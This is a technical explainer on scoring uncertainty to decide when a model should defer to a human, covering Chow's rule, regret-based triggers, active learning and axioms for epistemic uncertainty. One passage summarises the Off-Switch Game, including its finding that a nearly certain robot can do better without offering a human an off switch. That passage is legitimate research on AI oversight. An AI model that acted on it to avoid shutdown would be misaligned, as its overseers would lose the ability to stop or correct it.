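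The two scores differ most when hypotheses are certain. If half of the weight lies on a hypothesis that gives disease a probability of 0% and half on one that gives it 100%, mutual information is 1 bit and expected pairwise divergence is infinite. Schweighofer and colleagues consider infinity correct, because someone who had settled on one hypothesis would be infinitely surprised if the other turned out to be true. But the divergence is still infinite if the weight of one hypothesis falls to one in a million. It is also infinite for two hypotheses that give disease 0% and 1%, even though leaving the patient untreated is the best choice under both. A trigger based on the divergence would defer in all of these cases at any finite threshold, which makes it even stricter than the unanimity rule.

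To support their proposal, Schweighofer and colleagues tested how well the scores pick out unusual images. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs; ImageNet-O, which contains objects from outside the known categories; and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen unusual image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

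| Source of the hypotheses | ImageNet-O: mutual information | ImageNet-O: pairwise divergence | ImageNet-A: mutual information | ImageNet-A: pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling by a Monte Carlo method | 0.675 | 0.689 | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| Several versions of the last layer | 0.561 | 0.605 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| Several complete networks | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

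Expected pairwise divergence did better than mutual information in seven of the eight comparisons. Its advantage was largest where the networks differed only in their last layer. In that case, the plain entropy of the mixture also did better than mutual information on both collections, at 0.600 and 0.819. Mutual information gave its best detection on both collections with several complete networks, where it was practically tied with expected pairwise divergence on ImageNet-O and ahead on ImageNet-A. The choice of hypotheses therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between these two scores. The experiment measured the detection of unusual images, not the errors that remain after deferral, so it is only indirect evidence about which score is the better trigger.

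## Which score should trigger deferral, given the cost of a mistake?

Deferral takes up a doctor's time, and a second test can delay treatment or hurt the patient. If a developer can express these drawbacks in the same units as the harm from a wrong decision, they can find the best trigger by comparing the two.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule for a classifier that may decline to decide. The classifier should defer when T, the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve for the input, exceeds c, the loss from deferring. If an error has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0, T is the probability that the most probable label is wrong. For the scan with hypotheses A, B and C, the mixture gives a 79% chance that the organ is healthy, so T is 0.21. The model should therefore defer if deferring is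 less than 0.21 times as bad as a misdiagnosis.

Chow also showed that the error rate follows from how the deferral rate changes with the threshold, because inputs at a threshold of t have a probability t of error. For example, if raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.21 lets the model decide another 3% of all scans, those scans add about 0.6 percentage points to the share of all scans that it gets wrong. A hospital could therefore predict its error rate from unlabelled scans, provided that the model's probabilities are correct.

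Chow's derivation assumes the label probabilities are known. A Bayesian model has only the predictive mixture, so it calculates T from that. The result is a threshold on total uncertainty, which includes both label noise and disagreement.

A hospital may find it hard to weigh an hour of a doctor's time against a misdiagnosis. It could instead set a maximum error rate and have the model decide as many cases as possible within it, or set a minimum coverage, the share of cases the model must decide, and make as few errors as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* derives the best rule for each problem. Both rules still defer on the inputs with the highest T, and only the way of finding the threshold changes.

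### What the person taking over can save

A fixed cost c suits a biopsy that always reveals the diagnosis. A person who takes over can also make mistakes, and more of them on some inputs than on others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) therefore states Chow's rule with a cost that depends on the input. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests a natural form for it, a penalty when the expert is wrong plus a fixed fee. If an expert's error costs as much as the model's, the expected cost of deferring is the expert's error rate plus the fee. The model should then defer when

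T − (expert's error rate) > fee

The left-hand side is the number of errors that deferral saves per case. For the scan, it depends heavily on who takes over.

| Who takes over | Error rate after deferral | Errors saved per case |
|---|---|---|
| A biopsy that always reveals the diagnosis | 0 | 0.21 |
| A reader who sees only the scan but knows the true hypothesis | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| A reader who is wrong on 18% of such scans | 0.18 | 0.03 |

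The figure of 0.13 is the average label noise, weighted by the posterior. Someone who knew the true hypothesis would still be wrong 10% of the time under A, 20% under B and 10% under C. With a fee of 0.05, the model should send the patient for the biopsy or to the reader who knows the true hypothesis, but not to the reader with the 18% error rate.

The saving of 0.08 is the model's expected regret, which is how much more loss we expect from the model's decision than from the decision one would make knowing the true hypothesis. Expected regret is the right trigger when the person taking over faces the same label noise as the model, because no skill at reading the scan can remove that noise. Total uncertainty limits how much anyone could save, even with information beyond the input. Expected regret limits how much anyone could save by looking at the same input, so if it is below the fee, even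 the best reader of the scan is not worth consulting.

Deferring to a doctor who knows the patient's history can reduce the expected loss by more than the regret. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* describes the extreme case, in which a single observation of a new kind settles what looked like noise. Using regret as the trigger would then understate the benefit of deferring, while using total uncertainty could overstate it if the doctor's extra information settles only some cases.

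Estimating the saving directly requires data about the expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, start from a loss for the combined system of model and expert, and train the model on samples of the expert's decisions. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* adjusts the label probabilities according to the expert's loss on each label, then applies a version of Chow's rule. The model then defers on ambiguous inputs only when the expert handles them better. Scores based on disagreement between hypotheses use no data about the expert, so they rely on implicit assumptions instead. Using regret means assuming that the expert knows the true hypothesis and sees nothing that the model does not.

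### Regret as a trigger

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, turn this assumption into a decision problem. They compare the model with an ideal predictor that knows the true hypothesis and makes the best decision under it. Their loss has two cases:

- If the model decides, its loss is the loss of its decision minus the loss of the ideal predictor's decision on the same case.
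- If the model defers, its loss is a fixed cost δ.

The difference can be negative in a single case, since a poor decision sometimes turns out well, but it cannot be negative on average, because no decision has a lower expected loss than the ideal predictor's under the true hypothesis. Franc and Paplham prove that the best policy is to make the ordinary Bayesian decision when the expected regret is at most δ and to defer otherwise.

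Suppose first that the set of inputs the model decides is fixed. The ideal predictor's loss does not depend on what the model does, so minimizing the difference between the two losses is the same as minimizing the model's own expected loss. The best decision is therefore the one with the lowest expected loss under the predictive mixture. For each input, deciding then adds the expected regret and deferring adds δ, so the model should defer when the expected regret exceeds δ. The same argument with the ordinary loss in place of regret gives Chow's rule.

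The unanimity rule is the special case of the theorem in which δ is zero. Expected regret is a weighted average over the hypotheses, and a hypothesis adds nothing to it if the model's decision is the best one under that hypothesis. When δ is zero, the model therefore defers whenever another decision is strictly better under any hypothesis with positive weight. A positive δ lets the model act despite such a hypothesis if the hypothesis has a small enough weight or if the decision would do little harm under it.

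### A different score for each loss

The formula for regret depends on how one measures loss. Franc and Paplham derive it for three common losses. The last two columns of this table show the results of applying their formulas to the scan.

| Loss | What the model reports | Total uncertainty | Expected regret | Total, scan | Regret, scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | A number | Variance of the mixture | Variance score | 0.166 | 0.055 |
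| Log loss | A probability for each label | Entropy of the mixture | Mutual information | 0.741 bits | 0.197 bits |
| 0/1 loss | One label | 1 − max m | E[max p] − max m | 0.21 | 0.08 |

In the 0/1 row, max m is the mixture's highest label probability, which is the model's chance of being right. E[max p] is the average of the hypotheses' highest probabilities, which is the average chance of being right for someone who knew the true hypothesis. For the scan, max m is 0.79 and E[max p] is 0.87.

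Mutual information and variance are thus both optimal triggers, but for different tasks. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* similarly argues that the measure of uncertainty follows from the decision-maker's loss, so people with different losses may need different measures. Mutual information suits a model that produces probability forecasts and whose users' loss is proportional to the negative log of the probability it gave to the outcome. A clinic deciding whether to treat a patient does not usually have that kind of loss.

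*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a model's regret can depend on the loss. The true probability that a picture shows a cat is 0.9, but the model predicts 0.55. Its regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score, a squared-error loss for probabilities. Under 0/1 loss its regret is zero, because it still picks the most probable animal.

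The choice of loss can also reverse the ranking of two inputs. The previous section compared two scans, each with two equally weighted hypotheses. The hypotheses put the probability of disease at 40% and 60% for the first scan, and at 1% and 15% for the second. The second scan had the higher mutual information. Under 0/1 loss, however, the regret is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for the first scan and 0.92 − 0.92 = 0 for the second, since both of the second scan's hypotheses favour "healthy". A clinic that counts all misdiagnoses equally should therefore refer the first patient, whose scan has the lower mutual information.

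Now suppose that leaving a diseased patient untreated is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one. Treatment is then worthwhile above a 10% chance of disease. For the first scan, the chance is above 10% under both hypotheses, so treatment is the best choice under either and the expected regret is zero. For the second scan, the mixture gives 8%, so the model recommends no treatment. That is the best choice under the 1% hypothesis, but under the 15% hypothesis it has an expected loss of 9 × 0.15 = 1.35, compared with 0.85 for treatment. The difference is 0.5 and the 15% hypothesis has half the weight, so the expected regret is 0.25. The clinic should now refer the second patient instead of the first, although none of the four predicted probabilities has changed.

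*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) separates uncertainty about the outcome from uncertainty about the best decision. If every plausible hypothesis gives the same label a probability above 50%, that label is clearly the best one to report, even though the outcome may still be very uncertain. Log loss reflects uncertainty about the outcome, and 0/1 loss reflects uncertainty about the decision.

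Expected disagreement is missing from Franc and Paplham's table, but it has a similar interpretation. Hofman and colleagues consider an agent that draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and predicts with it instead of the mixture. Under log loss, the agent's expected regret is the expected pairwise divergence. Under 0/1 loss, if every hypothesis assigns probability 1 to one label, the regret is 1 when the drawn hypothesis disagrees with the true one and 0 otherwise, so the expected regret is the expected disagreement. If hypotheses with 10% of the posterior mass predict the minority label, the agent's expected regret is 0.18, while that of a model that predicts the majority label is only 0.10.

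When the hypotheses make uncertain predictions, expected disagreement still counts every difference in decisions as a full error. For the earlier pair of hypotheses at 49% and 51%, expected disagreement is at its maximum of 0.5, but the regret under 0/1 loss is only 0.01 because the two diagnoses are almost equally good. For a model that decides by the mixture, regret is a better trigger than expected disagreement and needs no more information.

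### A simulation with polynomials

Franc and Paplham tested the squared-loss version on artificial data. In each trial they drew the coefficients of a cubic polynomial at random and generated training points from it, adding noise whose variance rose from about 1.5 at x = −2 to 4.1 at x = 2. They compared three triggers, which used the variance score, the total variance, and the noise of a single fitted polynomial. The third trigger ignored disagreement. They measured each trigger by its average regret on the decided inputs over all levels of coverage.

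The variance score had the lowest average regret over 3,000 trials at every training set size. With few training points, total variance had almost the same regret, because disagreement made up most of it. As the training set grew, disagreement shrank but the noise remained, so total variance came to perform like the noise-only trigger.

The experiment confirms the theorem more than it tests the trigger's usefulness, because the true function belonged to the model's class, the model's noise assumptions were exactly correct, and the measure was the quantity minimized in the theorem. If Franc and Paplham had measured total error on the decided inputs, Chow's rule would have been optimal. Some critics argue that mutual information violates reasonable axioms for epistemic uncertainty. Franc and Paplham reply briefly that those axioms may not suit this task.

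### Limits on both errors and regret

A hospital may want to limit both quantities. It could require that at most 5% of the model's diagnoses are wrong, and also that at most 1% are wrong because of the model's ignorance and not because of noise. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule is then a threshold on a weighted sum,

(1 − λ)A + λE, with λ between ½ and 1

where A is the expected loss of the ideal predictor and E is the model's regret. Among all rules that respect both limits, the one that decides the most cases has this form. The same is true if the hospital fixes the coverage and one limit, and minimizes the other quantity.

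The proof attaches a price to each limit, u for errors and v for regret. The total loss on an input is A + E, so deciding it uses up u(A + E) of one budget and vE of the other. The model should decide the input if

uA + (u + v)E

is below a constant. Dividing by 2u + v makes the weights add up to 1 and gives λ = (u + v)/(2u + v). Regret counts towards both limits and noise towards only one, so noise never has the larger weight. If the limit on regret is slack, v is zero and λ is ½, which gives Chow's rule. If the limit on errors is slack, u is zero and λ is 1, which gives the rule of Franc and Paplham. The theorem also assumes that ties at the threshold have probability zero. This can fail under 0/1 loss, where many inputs have a regret of exactly zero, and the best rule may then have to choose among the tied inputs at random.

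Suppose one scan has A = 0.30 and E = 0.02, and another has A = 0.05 and E = 0.20. Chow's rule defers first on the first scan, which is noisier, because its total is 0.32 and the second scan's is 0.25. With λ = ⅔, the scores are 0.11 and 0.15, so the second scan, which has higher regret, goes to the doctor first. The order changes at λ = 0.58, so even a modest weight on regret is enough to reverse it.

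Paplhám and colleagues also built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew the true function, the noise and the density of the training data. They selected the 20% of inputs with the highest total risk and the 20% with the highest regret. Only about two fifths of the inputs in each group were also in the other. The inputs with the highest total risk were in the noisiest region, while those with the highest regret were where the fitted curve was wrong.

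In the theorem, A and E are the true values, which only someone who knows the true hypothesis can calculate, so a Bayesian model has to use its posterior averages instead. These are the right estimates given the model's beliefs, but a model that puts too little weight on the true hypothesis will underestimate its regret. Separating noise from regret is also hard in practice. On the two benchmark datasets where they clearly differed, combining a method's estimates of both came only slightly closer to the optimum than using the better estimate alone.

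### The stakes of a decision

The regret of the best available decision has an older name in decision theory, the expected value of perfect information, which is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn the truth before acting. Boncompte Pons (2018) credits Szaniawski with showing in 1967 that this value equals the lowest expected opportunity cost, which is the loss from not choosing the action that would have turned out best. When the hypotheses are about what an action would gain or lose, this value depends on the size of those gains and losses, whereas mutual information depends only on the probabilities.

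Suppose a model can take an action that is harmless and has a payoff of 1 under hypotheses with 99% of the posterior weight. Under a minority hypothesis with the remaining 1%, the action has a payoff of −C. Refraining has a payoff of 0. The model can also defer to a person who knows which hypothesis is true, which subtracts 0.5 from the final payoff.

| Cost of harm, C | Act | Refrain | Ask | Value of perfect information |
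|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

The middle columns give the expected result of each option. A model that asks gains 1 with probability 99%, refrains from acting otherwise, and loses 0.5 either way for asking. At C = 10 the answer is worth 0.10, less than the 0.5 lost by asking, so the model should act without asking. At C = 1,000 the answer is worth 0.99, so the model should ask.

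In every row, mutual information between the hypothesis and whether the action does harm is 0.081 bits, expected disagreement is 0.0198, and the variance score for the probability of harm is 0.0099. Because these scores don't depend on C, no fixed threshold on any of them can make the model act at C = 10 and ask at C = 1,000. A developer could vary the threshold with the stakes, but calculating the right threshold would require the same information about gains and losses as calculating the regret.

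The variance of the gain rises with the stakes, from 1.2 at C = 10 to about 9,900 at C = 1,000, but the value of asking stops rising at C = 99. Above that point the model would refrain if it could not ask, so asking is valuable only because the answer might let it act and gain 1. If asking reduces the gain by more than 0.99, the model should never ask, however large the possible harm. High stakes therefore favour deferral only when there is no safe alternative that sacrifices little gain.

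Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, derived a general formula for this kind of choice. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action to a human who then allows it or switches the robot off. If U is the action's value to the human and the human always chooses correctly, proposing the action instead of taking the better of the other two options is worth

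min( E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) )

In the example, the expected gain from acting is 0.99 and the expected harm is 0.01 × C. By default, the robot acts when the gain is larger and refrains when the harm is larger, so the value of asking is the smaller of the two.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a Gaussian belief about U. The value of asking grows with the standard deviation and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero. With a standard deviation of 2, the value of asking is 0.40 for an action with a mean of 1 and only 0.06 for an action with a mean of 3. Both actions have the same variance, but the second is less likely to be harmful, so the human would rarely reverse it.

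The formula assumes the human makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the person in the example gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. At C = 1,000, the expected gain from following the person's advice is 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.44. This is below the fee of 0.5, so the model should refrain without asking. With this person, asking is the best option only when C is between about 58 and 881.

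Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. Even under that assumption, a robot that is nearly certain about the action can do better by not asking. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

### When the answer also teaches the model

So far, the answer has affected only one decision. If the model also learns from it, deferral improves later decisions too. Active learning uses mutual information (as BALD) to choose informative labels, so it seems well suited to measuring this benefit, but it measures information about the hypothesis, which covers every possible input, including many that the model will never have to decide.

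In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) prove that observations can provide a lot of information about a function but almost none about the predictions of interest. In their example, a smooth unknown function matters only between 0 and 1, but the learner observes it, with noise, at the points M, 2M and so on up to M². When M is large, the points are so far apart that each observation provides about half a bit of new information about the function. Ten observations at 10, 20, …, 100 therefore provide about 5 bits. They barely improve any prediction of interest, because the function's values at those points have almost no correlation with its values between 0 and 1. As M grows, the mutual information between the observations and the function tends to infinity, while the information about those predictions tends to zero.

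Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much learning the label of one input is expected to reduce the entropy of the label of another, drawn at random from the inputs that matter. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses predict opposite diagnoses for a scan, each with certainty. The mutual information is 1 bit, and the diagnosis will show which hypothesis is true. If the hypotheses also make opposite predictions with certainty for 30% of future patients and agree on the rest, EPIG is 0.3 bits. If they differ only for the 1% of patients with a rare implant, EPIG is 0.01 bits.

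In an artificial classification problem with 100,000 unlabelled points, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing labels by BALD gave much lower accuracy than choosing at random. BALD picked points at the extremes, and it did worse as the pool grew and contained more of them. EPIG did not have this problem. On three standard datasets it matched or beat BALD with both random forests and neural networks. Its advantage was large on a handwritten-digit task where only 1s and 7s mattered but the pool contained all ten digits.

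Regret on the current case is also a poor criterion for choosing which label to acquire. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best single label is the one that most reduces the retrained model's expected regret, averaged over all inputs. High regret on an unusual scan may not be informative about other patients. In their benchmark, choosing labels by the true regret did about as well as random choice, or worse, on a collection of image datasets.

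A model that learns from deferral should therefore add the benefit for the current patient to the benefit for future patients. Suppose that asking a doctor is as bad as 0.1 misdiagnoses, and that the regret on the current scan is 0.02. The current scan alone does not justify asking. If learning the answer would lower the error rate by 0.0005 for each of the next 1,000 patients, it would prevent another 0.5 misdiagnoses, and the model should ask. With only 100 future patients, the total benefit would be 0.07, and the model should decide for itself.

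Calculating exactly how much a label would reduce future loss requires retraining the model for every candidate input and each of its possible labels, which is impractical for a neural network. EPIG avoids the retraining, but it measures the improvement in log loss, so a developer cannot add it directly to regret measured in misdiagnoses.

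## Does mutual information satisfy the axioms proposed for epistemic uncertainty?

Wimmer and colleagues proposed six axioms that a good measure of uncertainty should satisfy, rather than deriving a measure from a loss. Mutual information fails two of them, and no measure can satisfy all six in their strict form. Wimmer and colleagues concluded that mutual information is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, but they also thought it violated another axiom that it satisfies.

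### The six axioms

The simplest setting is a coin with an unknown chance of heads. Each possible chance is a hypothesis, and the posterior spreads its weight over the values from 0 to 1. In plain words, the axioms are:

- **A0:** Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- **A1:** Epistemic uncertainty is zero when all the weight lies on one hypothesis.
- **A2:** Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when the posterior is uniform.
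- **A3:** Spreading the posterior out without changing its mean never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. In the strict version, it always raises them.
- **A4:** Moving the whole posterior closer to 50%, without changing its shape, never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty. In the strict version, it always raises them.
- **A5:** Moving the whole posterior without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

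With more than two labels, the point that gives every label the same probability takes the place of 50%.

### Four beliefs about a coin

Wimmer and colleagues test the entropy-based measures on several posteriors. Four of them carry most of the argument (all values are in bits).

| Posterior over the chance of heads | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
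| Half the weight on 0, half on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.039 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.043 |

Statisticians often use the uniform posterior to represent complete ignorance, so A2 requires it to have the highest epistemic uncertainty. But its mutual information is only 0.28 bits. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when a learner is sure that the coin always lands on the same side but doesn't know which. Wimmer and colleagues write that such a learner "undoubtedly knows more than nothing".

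The last two posteriors have the same width, so A5 requires them to have the same epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues print 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the second figure is a mistake. Direct calculation gives 0.043 bits, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reports the same value in nats. Mutual information still fails A5, but only narrowly in this example. The failure is larger near 0 or 1. A uniform posterior from 0.6 to 1 also has a width of 0.4, but it scores 0.068 bits.

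Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. The formula supports this reading because mutual information is the average divergence of the hypotheses from the mixture. Under the uniform posterior, many hypotheses lie close to the mixture's 50%, but when half of the weight is on 0 and half on 1, every hypothesis is as far from the mixture as possible.

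### Mutual information and spread

Wimmer and colleagues also claim that mutual information violates A3. Their example moves from a posterior with half its weight on 0.45 and half on 0.95 to the uniform posterior. A3 does not apply here because the mean changes from 0.7 to 0.5. Mutual information also rises in the example, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, as they say a good measure should.

Mutual information satisfies even the strict version of A3. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), by four of the same five researchers and two others, proves this using Jensen's inequality. For a curve that bends downwards, such as entropy, the inequality puts the average of the curve below its value at the average. For example, two equally weighted hypotheses at 40% and 60% give a mutual information of 0.029 bits. Splitting the first evenly between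 30% and 50%, and the second evenly between 50% and 70%, keeps the mean at 50% and the entropy of the mixture at 1 bit. But the entropies at 30% and 50% average less than the entropy at 40%, and the same happens on the other side, so the average entropy falls and mutual information rises to 0.059 bits.

Total entropy satisfies only the weak version of A3, because it depends on nothing but the mean. Wimmer and colleagues count this against it.

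### A conflict between two axioms

No measure can satisfy both A2 and the strict version of A3. With two labels, we can spread out the uniform posterior by taking the weight on each chance of heads p and moving a share p of it to "always heads" and the rest to "always tails". The average chance of heads among the moved weight is still p, so this is the kind of spread that A3 describes. The resulting posterior has half its weight on 0 and half on 1. Under strict A3 it is more uncertain than the uniform posterior, but under A2 no posterior can be. The same construction works for any number of labels.

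The weak version of A3 avoids the contradiction by allowing ties. For a coin, a score equal to the posterior variance, but capped at 1/12 (the variance of the uniform posterior), satisfies A0, A1, A2, A5 and weak A3. However, it gives the same value to the uniform posterior and to a posterior split evenly between certain heads and certain tails.

Anyone who wants a strict measure must give up one of the two axioms, and A2 has the weaker justification. Sale and colleagues themselves call it controversial in statistics and decision theory. One difficulty is that "uniform" depends on how one describes the coin. Someone who describes it by the chance of two heads in a row, and spreads their belief evenly over that number, expects a single toss to land heads with probability 2/3. Statisticians also have other standard ways of representing ignorance, such as the Jeffreys prior, which for a coin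 puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform distribution does and has a mutual information of 0.44 bits.

Wimmer and colleagues raise a deeper problem in their closing remarks. A uniform distribution over a coin's bias can describe a person who knows nothing about the coin, or a person who knows that it came from a batch in which every bias is equally common. Both people have the same posterior, so no score computed from it can distinguish them. Some researchers conclude that ignorance needs a richer representation than a single probability distribution. This criticism applies to Bayesian models in general, so replacing mutual information with another score would not answer it.

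### The dispute over adding the parts

Total entropy is the sum of average entropy and mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues doubt that an ideal measure could have this form. On their view, when a learner has no data about a fair coin, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum, which is 1 bit on a common scale. If total uncertainty is the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty must then be 0, but its true value for a fair coin is 1 bit. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty and approaches it as data arrive.

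The argument relies on A2 again, because it assumes that epistemic uncertainty starts at its maximum. With mutual information and a uniform prior, the total of 1 bit splits into 0.28 bits of epistemic and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, without contradiction.

Another objection, which does not depend on A2, is that the figure of 0.72 is an average over the possible values of the noise, from 0 for a two-headed coin to 1 for a fair one. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise, and it changes as the posterior changes. This objection seems right, and it matters for anyone who reads average entropy as a property of the data. For example, a hospital that has trained a model on few scans cannot conclude from a high average entropy that the scans are ambiguous.

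Sale and colleagues defend treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by defining each part through a loss, which makes epistemic uncertainty the expected regret. All three quantities are averages under the same posterior, so the two parts add up to the total by construction. This gives the sum a clear meaning, but it does not make the estimate of the noise accurate.

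### Experiments with image classifiers

Wimmer and colleagues also looked for odd behaviour in practice. They trained classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They obtained ten hypotheses by training ten networks separately, and another ten by using a Laplace approximation, which trains one network, fits a Gaussian distribution around its parameters and draws ten samples from it.

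In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the average entropy, which is the estimate of noise, started high and fell as the training data increased. Wimmer and colleagues had expected it to start low and rise towards the true value. For the separately trained networks on CIFAR10, it was 0.71 with 1% of the training data and 0.05 with all of it. Mutual information with 1% of the data was 0.23, on a scale where the two quantities sum to at most 1.

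They then shrank the digits to about 3 × 3 pixels. The average entropy of the separately trained networks rose to 0.53, but their mutual information was only 0.01. Wimmer and colleagues had expected epistemic uncertainty to rise somewhat too. But low disagreement is not clearly wrong, because networks trained on many blurred digits may correctly agree that a blurred digit could be any of several digits.

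The results also depend heavily on the source of the hypotheses. For the same shrunken digits, the Laplace approximation gave a mutual information of 0.31, about 25 times as high. With 1% of the MNIST data, the two methods gave 0.77 and 0.02. Both methods used the same formula, so much of the strange behaviour probably comes from the hypotheses rather than from mutual information.

### Variance satisfies A5

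Sale and colleagues proposed the variance score, summed over the labels, as a repair. The following table combines their proofs with the results above.

| Axiom | Entropy and mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A0: never negative | Yes | Yes |
| A1: zero for a single hypothesis | Yes | Yes |
| A2: highest for the uniform posterior | Total only | Total only |
| A3: rises with spread | Epistemic strictly, total weakly | Epistemic strictly, total weakly |
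| A4: rises towards the centre | Total only | Aleatoric and total |
| A5: unchanged by a shift | No | Yes |

Sale and colleagues state without qualification that variance satisfies strict A3, but they prove only the weak version for total variance. For a coin, total variance is m(1 − m), where m is the mean chance of heads, so spreading the posterior around the same mean does not change the total variance.

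Average entropy fails A4 when the posterior is lopsided. For example, a posterior with 80% of its weight on a 35% chance of heads and 20% on a 98% chance has a mean of 47.6%. Raising both chances by one percentage point brings the mean closer to 50%, but average entropy falls from 0.776 to 0.770 bits because the 98% hypothesis loses more entropy than the 35% hypothesis gains, even after weighting.

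Sale and colleagues added two axioms. A6 requires aleatoric uncertainty to be zero when each hypothesis assigns probability 1 to some label. A7 requires that, when the labels are divided into two groups, the uncertainty for all the labels together is at most the sum of the uncertainties for the two groups. Variance satisfies both axioms, and so does entropy when computed label by label.

The advantage on A5 made little practical difference in their tests. They trained five networks on pictures of clothing or on CIFAR10 and checked whether images from other collections scored higher. As before, 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

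| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.895 | 0.882 |
| Clothing | Japanese characters | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR10 | House numbers | 0.760 | 0.761 |
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR10.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The label-by-label form may be more useful than the axioms it satisfies. On one body scan of a patient with cancer, the networks agreed closely about melanoma but disagreed about lung cancer and lymphoma, and a single total would not have shown this. Sale and colleagues suggest asking experts to label more examples of those two diseases instead of examples of every class.

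### Numerical labels

Some of the axioms change meaning when the label is a continuous quantity such as blood pressure. There is no uniform distribution over all real numbers, so A2 must be restricted to a bounded range. A0 fails for total entropy, because the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an entropy of −1.3 bits. Mutual information still satisfies A0, because it is an average of divergences, which are never negative.

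Mutual information also comes closer to satisfying A5. If every hypothesis's predicted mean rises by 10, the predictions shift without changing shape, so mutual information stays the same. But raising the noise under every hypothesis changes it. In the earlier Gaussian example with equal disagreement and noise, doubling the noise variance lowers mutual information from 0.50 to 0.29 bits.

Variance, however, satisfies only part of A1. Sale and colleagues state a stronger form of that axiom, in which epistemic uncertainty is zero only if a single hypothesis has all the weight. Variance fails this version for numerical labels because it is unaffected by differences in noise between the hypotheses.

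Bülte and colleagues adapted the axioms to numerical labels in *An axiomatic assessment of entropy- and variance-based uncertainty quantification in regression* (2026). In *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026), Goring, Paoletti and colleagues object that this version uses variance to decide which of two distributions is more spread out, which they argue "effectively guarantees" that variance-based measures pass. They add that variance cannot compare Cauchy distributions, whose tails are too heavy for them to have a variance, although some are more concentrated than others.

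Goring and colleagues instead measure the volume of the region where a distribution is densest. With α = 0.1, for example, the region must contain 90% of the probability. Epistemic uncertainty is this volume for the posterior over the model's parameters, and aleatoric uncertainty is the volume for the true distribution of the outcome. Because the two volumes belong to different spaces, total uncertainty is the aleatoric volume multiplied by a factor, rather than the sum of the two. The factor equals 1 when the model's prediction matches the truth and grows without limit as the prediction gets further from it.

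The volume score comes much closer than mutual information to measuring ignorance. For the coin, a uniform posterior has a volume of 1, the largest possible. A posterior made of two spikes, each 0.01 wide, near 0 and 1 has a volume of at most 0.02.

### Axioms as choices of a loss

Alamri and colleagues argue that the axioms are constraints on modelling choices and not universal requirements. Their clearest result concerns A5. Let G(p) be the lowest expected loss that a forecaster can achieve when the chance of heads is p. For log loss, G is entropy, and for squared error it is p(1 − p). Each loss yields a disagreement score,

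G(m) − E[G(p)]

where m is the mean of p and E is the average over the posterior. For two equally weighted hypotheses at m − d and m + d, with d small, the score is approximately

−½ d² G″(m)

where G″ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply G bends. A5 requires the score to stay the same when the pair moves, so G″ must be the same everywhere. Only a quadratic function has this property. Among losses that reward honest probabilities, A5 therefore selects squared error and rules out all others.

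Entropy curves most sharply near probabilities of 0 and 1, so mutual information gives extra weight to disagreement there. If every hypothesis gives a probability between 10% and 90%, the result of Alamri and colleagues also implies that mutual information in nats is between 2 and 5.6 times the variance, so the choice between the two scores matters less in that range.

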